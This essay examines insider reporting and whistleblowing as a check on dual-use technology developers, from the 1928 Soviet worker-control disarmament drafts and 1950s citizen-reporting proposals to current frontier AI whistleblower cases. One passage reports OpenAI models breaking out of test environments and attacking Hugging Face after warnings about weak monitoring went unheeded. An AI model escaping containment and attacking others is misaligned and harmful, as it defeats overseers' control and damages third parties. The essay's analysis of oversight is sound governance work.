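# Insider Reporting and Whistleblowing as a Check on Developers of Dual-Use Technology

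## What insiders can report and how a report becomes a check

Insider reporting occurs when an insider tells someone able to act about a breach or a danger. Insiders are current or former employees, contractors or advisers who know things that outsiders do not. Disarmament writers proposed insider reporting as a check on arms makers from 1928 onwards, and lawmakers and researchers now propose it for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models. It supplements inspectorates, the bodies that check whether states or companies are keeping to a treaty or a law. Inspectors usually arrive later than insiders and know less.

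Developers of dual-use technology make products or do research that can serve both peaceful and seriously harmful ends. A centrifuge plant that enriches uranium can supply a power station or a bomb programme. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), comparing AI with older arms control, points out that civilian reactors run on low-enriched uranium while weapons need highly enriched uranium or plutonium, so measuring enrichment helps an inspector tell the two uses apart. Inspection reveals less in biology, because the fermenter that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow a pathogen for a weapon, and its operators can clean it before a visitor arrives. The overlap is wider still in AI. In an example from Hickey's *The GPT Dilemma* (2024), computing power that a company allots to climate modelling can equally run military simulations, and a developer could adapt a model trained for medical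 diagnosis to battlefield triage.

Buildings and equipment therefore reveal little about intent. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) observes that in both nuclear arms and AI, much of what a violator would need also has a legitimate use, so monitors have to catch misuse late, once the machines are in place. *The Tragedy of Productivity* concludes that nobody could verify a limit on military AI, but that follows only if the verifier examines just hardware and software. A verifier can also learn from the people who chose the training data, approved the budget or know why the fermenter ran on a Sunday. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which examines ways to check a treaty on large-scale AI, lists the people who would know of an undeclared data centre: the engineers who use it, construction crews, security guards, suppliers of chips and power,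 and staff in finance and procurement. The developers' published credits name 287 contributors to GPT-4, excluding Microsoft's staff, and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. Automation of AI research may shrink such numbers, as the paper concedes, and a violator can pick a small and loyal team.

### Reporting, leaking, resigning and answering questions

Under the most common definition, from Near and Miceli's *Organizational Dissidence* (1985), whistleblowing occurs when current or former members of an organisation disclose illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices under their employer's control to people or bodies that may be able to do something about them. This includes a complaint to the company's own ombudsman. Ethical Systems' *Internal Reporting*, a guide to business ethics, instead uses "internal reporting" when an employee tells someone in the organisation and "external whistle blowing" when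 the employee goes to the press or an agency.

For monitoring, who controls a report matters more than whether it leaves the company. Whistleblowing is insider reporting against the wishes, or outside the control, of those responsible for the wrong or the danger. A technician who enters a failed test on the form her manager gave her is reporting. If the manager tells her to delete the entry and she takes it to the board, she is blowing the whistle, even though the report stays inside the company.

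The press can publish a leak but cannot enter a laboratory or demand a file. A resignation in protest may carry no information, because a person can leave without explaining why. Near and Miceli, borrowing from the economist Albert Hirschman, treat whistleblowing as "voice" and departure as "exit". David Robinson did both in 2026. He quit OpenAI, where he had overseen the safety reports for 12 model launches, and then wrote in The Atlantic that the company's culture was broken. *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (The Indian Express, 2026) reported his complaint that OpenAI releases systems and strengthens the safeguards when problems emerge. OpenAI answered that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to. This exchange could help an inspectorate decide where to look, but it offers no specific fact to check.

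A whistleblower comes forward intending to reveal a violation. In an interview, the inspector starts the exchange, and the interviewee may reveal a violation by accident, for instance by giving an answer that is inconsistent with a colleague's. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* distinguishes whistleblowing from interviews by this difference in intent, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also treats them as separate tools, both ready for use within a year.

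Designers have tried to organise insider reporting in three main ways. A worker committee is a standing body of employees, or of their unions, with a right to oversee the enterprise. An internal channel is a route to someone within the organisation, such as a manager, a hotline, a compliance officer or the board. One frontier AI developer's safety framework, for example, lets any employee raise suspected violations through a "Raising Concerns Policy". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave that framework 25 per cent for speak-up culture, because it guarantees neither anonymity nor freedom from retaliation (dismissal, loss of pay, legal threats or other harm done to someone for reporting). A legally protected external report goes to a regulator or another outside recipient, and the law forbids the employer to retaliate. An employee who suffers retaliation can typically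 sue or complain to an agency, and may win money or their old job back, as the legal research group LawAI explains in *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*.

### The six links

Near and Miceli describe whistleblowing as a run of four decisions. The observer decides whether the activity is wrong and then whether to report it; the organisation decides whether to stop the activity and whether to punish the reporter. A monitor needs a finer division, because a system can fail before anyone decides anything, and again between the decision to speak and the response. Every report has to pass six links:

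1. Someone sees the fact.
2. That person recognises it as a breach or a danger.
3. The person decides to speak.
4. The report reaches a recipient.
5. The recipient believes it.
6. The recipient acts.

A single broken link is enough to lose the report. If each link held four times in five, independently of the others, only about a quarter of breaches would lead to action.

In a hypothetical case, a frontier AI developer's safety policy requires a test before each release to find out whether the new model would give real help to someone making a biological weapon. The team is behind schedule and skips the test. Someone enters a passing result in the release record, but that result came from a test of an earlier version of the model six weeks before.

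An engineer tracing an unrelated fault through the computing logs notices that the test never ran, although the release record shows a pass. She can see the discrepancy because she has access to both. In a company that compartmentalises work so that each person knows only the part they need, one employee would know that no test ran that week, another would know that the record shows a pass, and neither would have anything to report. For treaty monitoring, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes showing employees what their employer has declared about their work and asking whether it matches what they know.

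She still has to judge whether she has seen a violation. Her evidence is ambiguous, because the policy may let a minor update rely on the earlier result, and six weeks of further training may count as minor. Near and Miceli expect people to judge an activity wrongful more readily when the evidence is unambiguous and the activity conflicts with their own values or the organisation's stated ones. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, warn that violations of AI rules may often not be clear-cut, and recommend a body that would tell an unsure employee whether she has reasonable cause.

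Even if an engineer is sure of her concern, whether she reports it depends on the harm she might suffer for it and on whether she thinks anyone will act. The prospect of action mattered more to US federal employees in a survey the Merit Systems Protection Board published in 1981. According to Near and Miceli, about 80 per cent put effectiveness among the two considerations that would most move them to report, while about 40 per cent named protection from retaliation. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that public employees generally have stronger whistleblower protection than private ones, so an engineer at a private company may well fear retaliation more than the surveyed employees did.

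When an employee reports a concern to a manager who is responsible for the release date, the report may go no further. Something close to this happened with GPT-4. In 2022 Microsoft tested the unreleased model on users in India without approval from the safety board it shared with OpenAI. Tasha McCauley, one of OpenAI's independent directors, learned of the test only because an employee told her after a board meeting, according to investigations by The Wall Street Journal and The New Yorker that Windows Central and Madhyamam summarise. The designer of a reporting system could not count on an employee telling a director in this way.

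Suppose the engineer's report reaches the head of safety, and the release team replies that the earlier result covers the new version. The engineer is not a specialist in such tests, and last month she lost an argument about a promotion. The log would show who is right, but the head of safety may dismiss her warning as resentment without opening it. Near and Miceli imagine the same first response to a disgruntled employee at a nuclear plant. An outside regulator has the added difficulty of sorting through many reports. The US Securities and Exchange Commission received about 24,980 tips in its 2024 financial year, and Beri and Baker cite an estimate of 30 to 50 staff to review them.

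A recipient may also believe the report and do nothing. Months before OpenAI's models broke out of their test environments and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, two employees emailed executives to say that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during testing, according to *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* (The New York Times, 2026). The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The reply, as the newspaper gives it, did not dispute the warning, and the employees said that no new safeguards followed. OpenAI's spokesman said that the company takes such concerns seriously and has internal channels for them. The account rests on messages that the newspaper saw and on unnamed employees, and the newspaper is also suing OpenAI over copyright. The account cannot establish that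 better monitoring would have prevented the attack. But the employees' report seems to have held through five links and failed at the sixth. The same thing happens in the invented case if the head of safety agrees that the test is missing but lets the release go ahead, or has no power to stop it.

An insider whose warning fails can take it to someone else. The OpenAI employees eventually went to a newspaper. In the 30 cases that Beri and Baker studied, half of the first reports went to someone inside the organisation, and at least 83 per cent of the last reports went outside it. They drew their cases from lists of famous whistleblowers whose reports got through, so the figures describe people who persisted and don't show how many gave up after one try.

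The three arrangements affect different links in this chain. A worker committee mostly strengthens the first, since its members have a right to inspect. Legal protection affects whether an insider decides to speak, and an internal channel affects whether there is someone to receive the report. Action depends on who has the power to stop a release, and none of the three grants that power by itself.

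### Breach and lawful danger

In the engineer's case, it matters who made the rule requiring the test. If a statute or treaty required it, the company broke the law. If only the company's own policy required it, quite possibly nobody did anything illegal. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* uses almost this example, a developer that releases a model without following the protocol in its safety policy. If no rule required the test, the engineer has only her own judgement that the release is dangerous.

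LawAI gives a clearer example of a danger that may break no law. A company's own testing finds that, after a little jailbreaking (prompting that gets around its safeguards), a model gives extremely effective help to someone trying to make a bioweapon. The company releases it anyway. The staff ran the test and recorded the result honestly, so unless a law forbids the release, there is no violation to report. California's general whistleblower statute protects people who report violations of law, so it would not cover an employee who took this result to the government. A later California law, SB 53, partly fills this gap.

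A recipient can usually check whether a reported breach occurred. One with access to the log, for example, can find out in an afternoon whether it contains a particular test run. Assessing a lawful danger requires judging how likely some harm is, and honest colleagues will disagree about that. Someone who reports such a danger is less sure of what she has seen and often has less protection, and the recipient may believe the report but have no authority to act on it.

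Rules for a new technology lag behind it, so a reporting system that accepts only breaches, though simpler, will miss any danger that no rule yet covers. A channel open to every worry fills up with disagreements about strategy. Near and Miceli set the limit at legitimacy, so an employee who merely suggests improvements to conduct she dislikes is not blowing the whistle. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* suggests that lawmakers look to cybersecurity, where people already report risks under a "good faith" standard and need not point to a broken law.

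### What monitoring asks for beyond grievance handling

A monitoring system has to reach a conclusion about every release and every site, including those that nobody complained about, whereas a grievance procedure deals only with the complaints it receives. For example, when an employee complains of unpaid overtime or a bullying manager, the personnel department investigates and then closes the file.

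For regular coverage, someone must work out which employees would see each kind of breach, then keep them in contact with whoever receives the reports, even when they have nothing to say. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that developers periodically send relevant staff to an office that the inspectorate secures, with all visits the same length so that anyone who reports something will not stand out. This is harder at large companies such as Amazon's cloud business and the chipmaker TSMC, which have around 100,000 employees each. Only some employees could go, and the inspectorate would have to check that the company was sending the right ones.

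Another way to get coverage is to make reporting somebody's job. Near and Miceli point out that internal auditors and ombudsmen already hold such roles, though they may come under unofficial pressure to keep quiet. One US Defense Department auditor said his superiors transferred him against his will after he reported a contractor's overpricing. If the engineer's company required a named officer to sign for each test, a missing signature would be easier to notice than a missing complaint.

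Monitors also have to interpret the absence of reports. Silence is evidence of compliance only to the extent that a breach would probably have produced a report, which depends on how well the six links hold. Successful deterrence also reduces the number of reports. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, relies on the possibility of whistleblowing to discourage violations, and if this works, there will be few violations to report. Silence is therefore consistent with a developer that ran every test out of conviction, one that was afraid to skip any, and one that skipped tests undetected because its engineer could not open the logs.

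## Giving the task to worker committees

The Soviet government proposed the fullest plan for worker committees with a right to look for breaches. On 15 February 1928 Maxim Litvinov, who led its delegation to the League of Nations disarmament talks in Geneva, submitted a draft convention to abolish every army, navy and air force within four years. The Soviet Union was not then a member of the League. *The USSR Proposes Disarmament* (Potyarkin and Kortunov, 1986) reprints this draft and a milder one that the delegation submitted on 23 March. The book's commentary takes the Soviet side throughout, but readers can judge the drafts without it.

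### Who would have sat on the commissions

The control chapter, Articles 45 to 57, provided for commissions at three levels, all to be set up within three months of the treaty's entry into force. A Permanent International Commission of Control would have equal numbers of representatives from legislatures and from trade unions and other workers' organisations, with no seats for ministries. Each country would have a national commission, on which delegates of the international commission would sit with representatives of unions, public associations, the peasantry and the rank and file of the armed forces. Local commissions would have a similar membership, with municipal bodies added.

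The international commission had to confirm the members of each national commission, which approved the membership of the local ones. Local commissions would both carry out and monitor disarmament in their districts. This is a weakness in a monitoring system because the people who destroyed a district's guns would also report that the guns were gone.

Article 54 barred several groups from the national and local commissions: professional ex-soldiers, officials of the war, navy and air ministries, owners and large shareholders of arms companies or of banks and trading firms with interests in arms, and senior employees of all these businesses. The March draft applied a similar but stricter ban to the international commission, excluding even small shareholders in arms companies. Frontier AI developers commonly pay staff partly in shares, so the March rule would disqualify much of the workforce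 that a committee is supposed to represent.

The Soviet delegation explained its choice of members in a memorandum attached to the February draft. It said that control should involve the classes "most interested in the speedy completion of disarmament", and that a commission chosen this way would be impartial. This is an odd notion of impartiality, since the drafters chose monitors for wanting the treaty to succeed. They also excluded the people who knew most about how armies and arms companies work. To make up for the lost knowledge, they added a committee of military, naval and air experts, which would answer technical questions under the commission's orders and have no vote.

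The commissions had wide powers on paper. Article 55 required each state to give them every facility to investigate the activities of the state, associations and private persons, and a commission could start an investigation solely because it had doubts about an activity. The international commission decided by majority vote, and its decisions bound every state. Enforcement was much weaker. The states would agree later on how to put pressure on a violator, and they could not use military means. Article 58 obliged each state to pass a law within a year making any breach a grave offence, so a government that broke the treaty would have had to prosecute itself.

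### From arms works to chemical plants

Articles 30 to 36 set out what the commissions would inspect. All production of listed weapons would stop when the treaty took effect. Companies would have a year to destroy plans, testing apparatus and models, and two years to dismantle arms factories and destroy machines used only to make weapons. Article 33 forbade anyone to prepare a civilian factory for arms production.

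Because of the word "only", a press that stamps nothing but cartridge cases would go, while a lathe that can turn either an axle or a gun barrel would stay. The memorandum conceded that this part of the plan was "particularly complicated", because any advanced industry has great potential for making arms. For products that an owner could quickly divert to military use, the plan limited quantities instead. Each country could make only as much explosive as its mines and builders needed, and keep only as many civil aircraft as its economy required, since a mechanic can soon fit an airliner with bombs.

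Article 30 also dealt with a conflict of interest that would otherwise have undermined the scheme. A worker who reported a hidden shell line put her own job at risk. The Soviet drafters therefore required the state to support arms workers out of the defence budget until their factory had new equipment or they had found other work. This support covered everyone whose job a successful report might end, whereas proposals for AI whistleblowers usually compensate only the person who reports.

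The February draft places nobody permanently inside a civilian plant. Litvinov had already called in November 1927 for workers' control of those chemical industries that a state could rapidly turn to war production. The idea reappears in Article 44 of the March draft, which proposed to cut armaments by between a quarter and a half instead of abolishing them. The factory's workers' committee or a trade union body "may" organise a permanent labour control in arms works, and in any works that could be adapted to make arms, to limit the possibility of breaches. In branches of the chemical industry that the international commission would list, such a control "shall" exist.

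The March draft put worker committees inside convertible factories, and required them in listed chemical plants, but gave them no defined powers. Suppose a dye works makes phosgene, which is both an ingredient of dyes and a poison gas, and a packer sees unlabelled cylinders leaving at night. Article 44 does not specify whether her committee could inspect the order book, enter the store or stop the lorry, or whom it should tell. Article 46 left the nature of labour control to a supplementary convention, due within three months after the treaty took effect, so states would have ratified the treaty before knowing what form of control they had accepted. Only the international commission had a stated right to investigate on the spot, and it needed reasonable suspicion of a breach. A committee's report would be the obvious source of such suspicion, but no article links these reports to the commission's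 investigations.

### The reception at Geneva

The delegates argued mostly about other things. In *Lord Cushendun Unmasks The Soviet*, a newspaper's text of his speech, Britain's Lord Cushendun objected that the control commission was "an entirely new body" which would settle disputes in place of the League's own Council. He added that Article 58 would oblige states to repeal the League's founding treaty, because that treaty allows military action in some cases. In a further instalment, he complained that the draft contained no sanction against a state that broke it. This was a fair criticism, because nobody had the power to act on any breaches the committees found.

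*M. Litvinoff's Fancy* reported that France's delegate counted one supporter of the plan among 19 speakers, Count Bernstorff of Germany. People in the lobbies thought the plan was propaganda. According to the Press Association's *Soviet Appeal*, Turkey's delegate also asked for the plan to be studied. The chairman, John Loudon of the Netherlands, moved that the proposals matched the ideals of mankind but that nobody could carry them out in the world as it was.

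The commission rejected the first draft, and in April 1929 it rejected the principles of the second. In December 1930 the Soviet delegation objected to the commission's own text in a long declaration, which Potyarkin and Kortunov also reprint. The delegation protested about tanks, bombers, submarines and reserves but did not mention labour control. It declined to give an opinion on supervision in general, because everything depended on how far states would really disarm. Perhaps the delegation thought cuts mattered more than inspection, but it evidently did not think worker committees were worth fighting for, and no government ever tried them.

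### Committees without independent unions

The most damaging objection is that a committee can be no more independent than the organisation that supplies its members, and the Soviet Union had no independent unions. The evidence comes from the International Labour Office's *The Trade Union Movement in Soviet Russia* (1927), which relies heavily on Soviet union documents and union leaders' statements to their own congresses. Under the labour code of 1922, an association could call itself a trade union only if it registered with the existing union federation, which could reject any group it considered undesirable. The political authorities controlled the right to hold meetings. Workers could choose whether to join a union, but the unions were "not free agents" and had to follow the policy of the movement as a whole.

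The same code gave factory committees rights against employers that few works representatives anywhere could match. Management had to provide premises, heating and light, and to pay the committee's costs up to 2 per cent of the wage bill, with no right to see its accounts. One member served full time on normal pay in a workplace of under 300 people, and five did in a workplace of more than 5,000. An employer could not dismiss a committee member unless the union agreed. Anyone who obstructed the committee's lawful work faced at least six months in prison.

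All these protections were against the manager, so none helped a committee that found a breach ordered by the government, which in the Soviet Union owned most of the large factories. The rule on dismissal made matters worse, because it gave the final say over a troublesome member to a trade union that followed the ruling party. Members from other countries could have outvoted the Soviet ones on the international commission, but a committee inside a Soviet chemical works would have had no foreign members. Under a treaty that relied on such committees, British plants would have been monitored more closely than Soviet ones, which is a good reason for a British government to refuse it.

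The international commission might not have used its power of confirmation to keep out the state's nominees. The International Labour Organization, to which the Labour Office belonged, had a similar problem, since each member state sent a workers' delegate to its yearly conference. The Spectator (1928) assured readers that scrutiny of credentials guaranteed a genuine expression of workers' opinion. However, *Soviet Employers in the ILO* recounts that when the Soviet Union joined in the 1930s, the conference admitted its worker delegate without challenge and the other workers' delegates welcomed him. The rules allowed a challenge, but members were glad to have a great power at the conference. By 1951 The Spectator's *Moscow Hand-outs* was complaining about delegates from unions that governments controlled.

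Worker committees that are independent of the state can also fail as a check. In 1917, before the Communists absorbed them, Russian factory committees ran themselves. Most looked only to the interests of their own factory, according to the International Labour Office. They sent agents into the provinces to buy up fuel and raw materials at absurd prices, and some joined with the employer to raise the price of what the factory made. A committee like that would be a poor check on a secret arms contract that kept its factory open.

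Elsewhere, employers often set up the committees themselves. *Worker Voice* (Patmore, 2016) compares workplace representation in Australia, Canada, Germany, Britain and the United States between the wars. Employers in all five countries became interested in works councils and similar schemes at the end of the First World War, when they faced industrial unrest and feared Bolshevism. American employers did so again in the early 1930s as unions grew stronger. The schemes generally did not survive the period, though a few did, such as the one at the Rowntree confectionery company in Britain. Germany's councils, which were based on a 1920 law, returned after the Second World War. An AI company that creates a staff safety committee under public pressure may likewise drop it once the pressure eases.

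### What employees of AI companies have instead

No frontier AI developer has a worker committee with the kind of investigative power that the 1928 drafters had in mind. What employees mostly have is the ability to complain together. The best-known instance is *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a letter that 13 current and former employees, 11 of them from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published in June 2024. It asked companies to make four commitments:

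1. Not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism of the company over risks, and not to punish such criticism by taking away pay that people have already earned.
2. To create an anonymous process for taking concerns about risk to the board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation.
3. To support open criticism, so that current and former employees can raise such concerns in public as long as they protect trade secrets.
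4. Not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

All four commitments concern what happens once an employee knows something. They would make her more likely to speak and her report more likely to reach its recipient, but they would not give her access to logs she cannot open now. The signatories also did not ask for a standing body. A company that strictly compartmentalises its work could honour all four commitments and still receive no reports, because its employees might not know enough to make one.

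Larger groups have used the same method to change what a company does. In 2018 several thousand Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage, and Google let the contract lapse. In May 2024 nearly 200 people at Google DeepMind signed a letter asking the company to end its military work and set up a governance body to prevent such work in future. That body would be closer to a monitoring institution, although the signatories wanted the company's leaders to create it.

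In the autumn of 2026, protest at Google achieved at least some of what a formal report had not. Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind, has said that in September he made a protected disclosure (a report that the law shields from retaliation) about a contract term barring criticism of Google for life, and that nothing changed. After resigning over military work, he published the term on 21 October, and dozens of British staff joined an internal discussion of it, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*. Nine days later, an executive told staff that Google would not enforce the term against people who left. Google also softened new employees' contracts but did not change existing ones.

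It is impossible to tell how much the staff achieved and how much the newspapers did. The fact at issue was also one that staff could check themselves. Once Kirsch had published the term, his colleagues could look for it in their own contracts, and some found it. They could not have checked for a skipped safety test this way.

Workers acting collectively can also side with the people a monitor should be watching. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned and Altman returned. The employees may well have been right about the board's conduct. But an employee with a safety concern might have taken it to those directors, and most of them left the board within days.

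### Rights to see documents

In Britain, a union drive can lead to a right of access to the workplace and to safety documents. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that about 300 of Google DeepMind's London staff were seeking to join the Communication Workers Union, partly in protest at military contracts. An employer can ignore a union it does not recognise, but a recognised union may appoint safety representatives under regulations from 1977. These representatives can inspect the workplace, normally every three months, investigate hazards and complaints, speak to government inspectors, and see and copy the documents that health and safety law requires the employer to keep.

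In Germany, employees can elect a works council in any workplace with at least five permanent staff. The council must by law check that the employer obeys the laws that protect employees, and the employer must give the council the documents it needs to do so. Since 2021, the law has also treated an outside expert as necessary when the council has to assess the introduction or use of AI at work. An employer cannot summarily dismiss a council member unless the council or a court consents.

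Works councils and British safety representatives have a right to information that letters and protests don't provide, but it is meant to protect the people who work in the building. A works council could ask for the records of a system that ranks staff for promotion. It would struggle to show that it needs the results of a bioweapons test on a model meant for customers, because the people in danger are mostly outside the company. A British safety representative faces the same limit, since the log of a model's release test is not normally a health and safety record. These laws also don't apply in California, where much of the work at the leading American developers takes place.

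This suggests a cheaper option than creating a new institution. A legislature could require developers to record every release test and add those records to the documents that elected worker representatives may inspect. The representatives would already have paid time, protection from dismissal and a way to contact an inspector. They would need training, and the law would have to state that their job covers danger to the public.

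### Choosing, equipping and removing the members

If the whole workforce elects the committee, sales and support staff may outnumber the people who run the tests, and the committee could end up with nobody who would recognise a breach. Reserving seats for the teams that evaluate models, run the computing clusters and approve releases would help, as would letting contractors vote. The ballot should be secret, and more than one organisation should be able to put up candidates. Under the Soviet rule of one union per enterprise, dissatisfied workers had no rival list to vote for. Executives should not stand for election. Barring every shareholder would go too far at an AI company, but members could disclose their holdings and stay out of decisions that affect a sale of shares.

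Access works best when the law lists the records a committee may open and lets it open them without suspecting wrongdoing. In the case of the skipped biological-weapons test, a committee member with access to both the computing log and the release record might have found the discrepancy in a routine check. Broad access also creates a security risk, because each person who has it is another target for spies and thieves. A large committee could elect three or four members for this work and have them vetted, provided that neither the company nor the government can use vetting to choose the members.

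Committee members also need time and advice. Under the scale in the Soviet labour code, a company of 3,000 would free three members from their ordinary work, which seems about right for reading test records at a developer that releases a model every few months. For specialist questions, the committee should choose its own expert at the company's expense. The February draft sensibly kept experts as advisers, because without them a committee that cannot follow the evidence will defer to whoever can, usually the team it is checking.

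The power to remove a committee member matters as much as the power to appoint one. The people who elected a member should be able to recall her by a vote, and a court should be able to remove her for serious misconduct. If the employer, a union headquarters or a ministry can remove members on its own, it controls the committee whatever the election rules are. A member also needs a guaranteed return to her old job, which the Soviet code did provide, or ambitious staff will not stand for election.

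The March draft left open whom the committee reports to, and a designer should settle this first. If it reports only to management, it is just an internal channel with elected members. Reporting only to the government is useless when the government is the violator, as it may be in a military AI programme. It would be sounder to send findings to the company's board and the inspectorate at the same time, and under an international treaty to the international inspectorate as well. The committee should also report on a fixed schedule, even when it has found nothing, and list the records it opened and the sites it visited, so that inspectors can tell whether it looked for violations.

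### Signs of capture

Soviet trade union leaders spoke openly about the failures of factory committees, and an outside auditor could detect much of what they described. The International Labour Office quotes complaints from 1926 that union representatives in private firms took gratuities from the employer on top of their official funding. In large factories, committee chairmen and secretaries had so much paperwork that they never appeared in the workshops. Some committees met with private owners to discuss improving the business, until the central union council told them to stop. Workers in private firms avoided telling union representatives about their hours and wages, and many owed the employer for advances on their pay.

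Similar signs could appear at an AI company. A committee member might receive a discretionary share grant. The committee might spend its meetings on how to speed up safety reviews, hold inspections on dates that management proposes, and report only findings that the company has already announced. These signs would not prove capture, since a good company may have few problems to find. An inspectorate could test for capture by comparing the committee's findings with its own, or by privately asking a random sample of staff whether they would take a problem to the committee.

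Other signs of state control are candidates who stand unopposed, rival unions that are refused registration on a technicality, and members who lose their seats when they lose official favour. Turnover alone is a poor guide. Soviet elections in 1926 replaced between 50 and 60 per cent of factory committee members, but the more active ones mostly stayed. The behaviour of ordinary workers was a better guide. In 1925 they repeatedly went on strike against the wishes of their own unions, which they had apparently given up on. If employees of an AI company keep taking serious warnings to newspapers while their elected committee reports that all is well, they have probably given up on the committee too.

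## Making reporting a citizen's duty under a disarmament treaty

The Soviet drafts assigned the search for breaches to a few chosen representatives of the workers. In the 1950s, several American writers proposed instead that a disarmament treaty oblige any citizen who learned of secret weapons work to report it to an international inspectorate, even if the citizen's own government had ordered the work. The physicist Leo Szilard had laid out an early form of the idea in 1946, according to *Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century* (2023), the report of a Princeton University workshop.

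### Looking for people who know

Lewis Bohn worked on the idea from 1956, when he wrote a memorandum for the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force. Inspectors ordinarily look for missiles, factories or the shock waves of a bomb test. Bohn wanted them to also look for people who knew about these things, and called this "non-physical inspection". RAND's *Psychological inspection* (1960) describes it as seeking violations "in people, not in places", and recommends it partly because it would suit almost any kind of arms limit, since somebody has to know about a violation whatever the weapon.

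Bohn wanted guards, clerks, accountants, police officers and aviators, as well as scientists, to report violations, according to Crawford, Cleminson and colleagues (1982) in *Compendium of Arms Control Verification Proposals*, a Canadian defence ministry catalogue. To get them to come forward, he proposed that every government in the treaty make it a crime to break the agreement or to hide a known breach from the control agency, in a passage that Rotblat (1993) reprints in *Societal Verification*. Governments would also have to publicise these laws, and failing to do so would itself count as a major violation, because a state could otherwise pass the laws and keep the public from hearing of them.

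Bohn also suggested that the agency stage "dummy" violations from time to time to see whether anyone reported them. This idea is especially useful because it would let the agency measure how well the reporting system works. If people reported only two of 20 staged violations, the agency would know that a year without reports was weak evidence of compliance.

A small group might still keep a secret, so Bohn added compulsory questioning. Each country would list perhaps 1,000 people likely to know of a violation, and inspectors would question them with a lie detector or a similar device. When he applied the scheme to a nuclear test ban in 1962, he reduced the list to about 100 top officials and scientists, and would have used the lie detector only if someone could make it reliable. The psychologist E. B. McNeil considered techniques including truth serums, hypnosis and electrodes in the brain,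 but settled for training inspectors to notice suspicious behaviour.

### Melman's "inspection by the people"

Seymour Melman, who taught industrial engineering at Columbia University, arrived at a similar plan after studying what physical inspection would miss. *Inspection for Disarmament* (Melman, 1958) identified several stages of missile production that inspectors could control. The gyroscopes that steer a long-range missile, for example, need machine tools that few factories can make. But a violator could build much of the guidance electronics from parts sold in radio shops. One contributor compared finding an underground launch site from the air to picking out manhole covers from 50,000 feet. No one could tell from factory records how many weapons a country had made before inspections began.

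Melman answered that a violator could find substitutes for most parts and fuels but would still need a great many people. He estimated that 200 to 400 large missiles could devastate one of the world's larger countries. Each missile cost about $2 million, equivalent to 400,000 hours of labour at $5 an hour, or 200 years of one person's work. The whole arsenal would take 40,000 to 80,000 person-years. Melman thought a violator would have to finish in about two years, which implies a full-time workforce of 20,000 to 40,000.

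He proposed to turn this workforce into a source of information as follows:

1. The treaty makes it the duty of citizens in every member country to report violations to the inspectorate.
2. The inspectorate receives guaranteed time on radio and television and space in newspapers, which it uses to explain why a violation endangers everybody.
3. It tells the public what to look for, such as parts made to the tolerances of a precision gyroscope, military components in a college workshop, or certain kinds of accident.
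4. It announces a postal address in the capital, then sends a constant stream of its own letters and parcels there from all over the country. If any go missing or arrive opened, somebody is interfering with the channel.
5. Anyone who reports secret production automatically comes under the inspectorate's protection, which can include a safe place nearby and help in moving abroad.
6. Inspectors follow up the report, with unrestricted access to places and people.

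The third step deals with compartmentalisation, which Melman knew was common in American industry. A machinist who does not know what his part is for cannot report that it is for a missile, but he can compare its drawing with a published tolerance. This method also produces many false alarms from factories that do precise work for ordinary customers.

The test letters are useful only if a censor cannot tell them from real ones, so Melman wanted chemists to help choose the inks, papers and adhesives. Even a perfect delivery record would not show whether the police were watching people at the postbox.

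By 1962 Melman had made the scheme tougher. In the version that Crawford and colleagues summarise, citizens could be punished for failing to report, national leaders had to take part in the inspectorate's broadcasts, and the inspectorate's staff had diplomatic immunity so that they could shelter people. The scheme also offered rewards.

Much of the argument depends on how many people are involved. Bansak (2012) quotes Melman's claim that "only one leak of information" would be enough to frustrate the use of a secret stockpile. Suppose that each of 20,000 workers independently has a one in 10,000 chance of reporting. The probability that at least one reports is then about 86 per cent. It falls to about 3 per cent for 287 people, the number credited with work on GPT-4, and to about 0.06 per cent for six.

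Melman asked three teams to devise ways of cheating, and one of them described weapons that as few as six people could operate. That team thought the most promising way to cheat was to hide finished weapons while the treaty was coming into force, and Melman agreed. His scheme is therefore strongest against mass production and weaker against the evasion he considered most likely to succeed, although hiding the weapons would take more than six people. The assumption that workers decide independently whether to report is also optimistic, because a single public arrest could silence thousands of them at once.

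### Treaty clauses, rewards and asylum

Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn, two American lawyers, turned the idea into a legal text in their book *World Peace Through World Law*, which proposed a revised United Nations Charter with a UN Inspection Service to supervise disarmament. Rotblat reprints the two paragraphs on reporting by citizens. The first requires any person with information about a violation to report it immediately, and requires the General Assembly to make rules for rewards and for the asylum of people who report "and their families". The second forbids any nation to penalise a person or organisation, "directly, or indirectly", for supplying information.

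The word "indirectly" matters because a government that may not prosecute a chemist can still arrange for her to lose her job or her flat. Asylum for relatives matters too, because a state can punish the people a reporter leaves behind. Jerome Wiesner, an engineer who became President Kennedy's science adviser, likewise wanted the treaty to guarantee a reporter and his family sanctuary abroad whenever they asked for it.

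Asylum protects a family only once it has crossed the border or reached a building the police cannot enter, so any promise of asylum must include Melman's local shelter. The promise may also attract false reports, because in a country whose citizens cannot freely leave, some people would invent a violation to get their whole family abroad.

Szilard proposed the largest cash reward, a tax-free $1 million (more than $10 million today), in *The Voice of the Dolphins* (1961), a work of fiction. The accused government would pay it and could recover the money if the information turned out to be wrong. Wiesner suggested $100,000 or more for reporting a violation that inspectors could verify. A government that has just been caught cheating might not pay. An inspectorate could avoid this by collecting a deposit from each state as it joins the treaty.

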